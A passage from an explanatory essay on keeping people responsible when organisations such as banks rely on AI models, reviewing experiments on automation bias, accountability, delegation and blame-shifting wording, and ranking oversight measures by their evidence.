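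A bank that copied this scheme would have to be careful about which decisions it treats as reversible. Someone whose password reset fails will complain within minutes. A bank can in principle reverse a loan refusal just as easily, but the applicant may never learn that it should be reversed.

### Leaving the supervisor a real choice

In the drone experiment, supervisors felt clearly less responsible only when the AI left them a single possible action. This supports giving supervisors at least two workable options. For example, a loan officer could either accept the model's decision to reject an application or send the application to a human underwriter.

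The experiment gives the measure limited support, because it didn't test whether people would have caught a bad suggestion. Accuracy also improved only in the group with a single action, and *Don't blame me* asks whether the law should require a human at all in such cases. A person who can only press one button adds no judgement and gives the organisation someone to blame.

The measure fails if officers can't realistically use the second option. If the underwriters have a six-month backlog, or the bank marks officers down for each referral, nobody will press the button. *Don't blame me* argues that oversight built on such pseudo-choices shouldn't satisfy the AI Act.

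IMDA also suggests letting reviewers edit an agent's plan instead of just approving or rejecting it, and requiring them to write a justification before high-risk actions. Writing a reason should make it harder to treat the decision as the model's, but officers under pressure could paste "consistent with model score" into every file. The guidance doesn't cite a test of either design.

### Stating the means as well as the goal

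In die-roll experiments by Köbis and colleagues, far more participants stayed honest when they wrote explicit rules for a system than when they set a dial towards profit. This supports making people spell out what a system should do. The experiments provide strong evidence about cheating but weaker evidence about felt responsibility, which showed no clear pattern.

Nils Köbis told the Max Planck Institute for Human Development that regulators should limit vague, goal-only instructions in sensitive areas such as finance and healthcare, and require logs of what people delegate. But Zoe Rahwan pointed out in the same interview that a log of someone typing "maximize my profit" doesn't show whether they meant it innocently.

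Köbis also described follow-up work led by Neele Engelmann. Explaining how the system worked didn't reduce unethical use, but people misused a setting less when it was labeled "maximize cheating" instead of "maximize profit". Companies are unlikely to sell software with that label, but a bank could label a setting with its consequence, such as "refuse more people who would have repaid", next to the number of defaults the setting would avoid.

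In the lending case, nobody at the bank told the model to mark down people who move house. Companies use models that learn partly because they find patterns nobody thought of, so the manager can't state those rules in advance. But the manager could forbid certain factors beforehand, then read and sign a list of the factors the model relies on before its release. After signing a list that includes "number of recent addresses", the manager would find it harder to say later that the model came up with that factor alone.

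### Telling people beforehand that they must answer

Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known early experiment on accountability and automation errors in 2000. Their participants also worked with an automated aid that sometimes missed events or gave wrong directions. Those who were told they would have to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer events and followed fewer wrong directions.

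It matters what people have to answer for. If a bank questions its loan officers only about their speed, it can't expect them to catch more of the model's mistakes.

The effect was less clear among professionals. In an earlier study of airline pilots in simulated flights, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that holding pilots accountable made no significant difference to their performance. When the researchers reanalysed the data, they found that pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation against other instruments more often and made fewer errors. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, likewise reported less bias among people who saw themselves as accountable.

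One explanation is that the pilots already expected to answer for everything they did in a cockpit, so an experimenter's instruction added nothing. The link between feeling accountable and checking fits the idea that formal duties affect behaviour through what people feel. But the researchers found this correlation afterwards, and careful pilots may be more likely both to check their instruments and to say they feel accountable.

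Few newer studies seem to have tested accountability with AI. In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, León, Chiou and Wilkins (2021) had 40 people work alongside an AI system and found that accountability made them share more resources. This finding concerns cooperation and doesn't show that accountable people would catch more of an AI's errors. In a thesis at Arizona State University, Wilkins wrote that it was unclear whether the older results apply to current technology. A chatbot that gives fluent reasons for a wrong answer may be harder to doubt than a 1990s cockpit aid.

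The bank could try this measure cheaply. At the start of each quarter, it could tell the manager that an outside panel will pick five refusals at random and ask the manager to justify them. The panel shouldn't reveal what it hopes to hear, or the manager may just prepare to agree with it.

### Whether it matters who "decided"

A bank can write "the AI refused your application" or "we refused your application after our model gave it a low score". Both describe the same event, but only the second identifies the bank as the one that refused.

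Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, review how people come to treat AI systems as human-like. They argue that in a sentence like "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France", the verb presents the software as a speaker with intentions. They acknowledge that such grammar may not cause people to see AI as human-like, but it could strengthen the tendency. They suggest the term "agentic tool" for a system that acts with some autonomy towards goals that people set. Their paper is a narrative review and their argument about grammar is theoretical, so experiments are needed to show whether wording affects blame.

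In 2010, the psychologists Caitlin Fausey and Lera Boroditsky ran the clearest experiment on how wording affects blame, though it did not involve AI. They gave people descriptions of accidents, worded either as a person doing the damage or as the damage just happening. People blamed the person more, and set higher financial penalties, with the first wording, even when they had also watched a video of the event.

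The results for AI are more mixed. In 2020, Ziv Epstein and colleagues found that describing an art-making AI as an agent instead of a tool affected how people divided credit and responsibility among the humans involved. But Dawtry and Callan found that the label "autonomous robot" did little to excuse the manager, and the name "Alex-3" was associated with less careful checking only in organisations that already had "AI employees".

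None of these experiments compared "the AI decided" with "the bank decided, using an AI". A researcher could test it by giving people the same newspaper story in three versions:

- "An AI refused 400 applicants."
- "The bank refused 400 applicants on the basis of an AI's scores."
- "400 applicants were refused."

The last version names nobody, and Fausey and Boroditsky's results suggest that it could excuse the bank as much as the AI version does. If a style guide banned only phrases like "the AI decided", staff might still write sentences that don't say who decided.

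Better wording takes little effort and is usually more accurate, but it can't replace the work it describes. For example, a bank can write "we take full responsibility" in every letter even if nobody reads the quarterly reports.

### An audit with 100 points

An organisation could check whether its staff's sense of responsibility has shifted by asking them. Suppose the bank first divides 100 points according to who is responsible for noticing that the model refuses the wrong people, based on job descriptions and its contract with the software company. It then asks each duty-holder to do the same. The numbers in this example are invented.

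| Who divided the points | Loan officer | Manager | Head of lending | Software company | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal assignment | 10 | 60 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Loan officer | 5 | 35 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Manager | 25 | 20 | 10 | 25 | 20 |
| Head of lending | 10 | 70 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| Software company's representative | 10 | 50 | 30 | 5 | 5 |

The four of them claim 5, 20, 5 and 5 points for themselves, 35 in total. The other 65 points represent work that the bank has assigned to someone who thinks it belongs mostly to others. The manager accounts for 40 of those 65 points.

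The manager wrongly gives the model 20 points, and gives the loan officer and the software company 15 too many each. If the bank convinced the manager that a model can't be responsible for anything, and the manager took back all 20 points, the manager's share would still be only 40. The head of lending gives the model nothing but also claims 15 points too few, which a questionnaire only about the AI would have missed.

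A mismatch like this would show that people disagree with the formal assignment and where the bank should start asking questions, but it wouldn't prove that anyone had been careless. The manager may claim only 20 points because the bank allows two hours a quarter for the job, which would make the answer a fair description of a bad arrangement. The manager may also have read "responsible" as "likely to get the blame" or "part of the cause". The formal figures are also a judgement, since no employment contract values a duty at 60 points.

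It also would not prove that the AI caused the shift, because the manager might have claimed 20 points before the bank bought the model. To find out, the bank could introduce the model in a randomly chosen half of its regions and run the audit in every region before and after. If the share of responsibility managers claimed fell only in the regions with the model, the model would be the likely cause.

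A perfect match would prove even less, because staff could produce one by memorising their job descriptions. The bank should compare the answers with what people do, for example by checking whether the manager opened the last report. It should also ask each person to rate separately, from 0 to 100, how responsible they are for the task, because two people can both be fully responsible for it. With only four respondents, anonymity is impossible, so an outsider should collect the answers.

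### The measures ranked by evidence

The ranking goes by how well experiments support each measure as a way to make people take more care or feel more responsible.

| Rank | Measure | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Making people state the means | Randomised experiments with real money found far less cheating | No clear effect on felt responsibility |
| 2 | Accountability before the decision | A randomised experiment found fewer automation errors | No significant effect on pilots, and few tests with AI |
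| 3 | Leaving a real choice | A randomised experiment found a large difference in felt responsibility | No test of whether people took more care |
| 4 | Careful wording | Randomised experiments found effects on blame | Mixed results with AI, mostly among onlookers |
| 5 | Named owners | Surveys and companies' own descriptions | No controlled test |
| 6 | A general duty of human oversight | Article 14 doesn't apply yet | People in experiments often miss automated errors |

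The audit isn't in the table because it measures a problem and doesn't fix one, and nobody seems to have tested it. The middle of the ranking is debatable, since someone who cares mainly about whether victims blame the right party could rank wording above a real choice.

Human oversight ranks last because the evidence counts against relying on it alone, though it might work much better if organisations tested their reviewers with planted errors. Naming an owner ranks low only because nobody has tested it in an experiment. In practice, the bank probably has to name an owner first, because it can't warn someone that they will have to answer for the refusals until it has decided who that person is.
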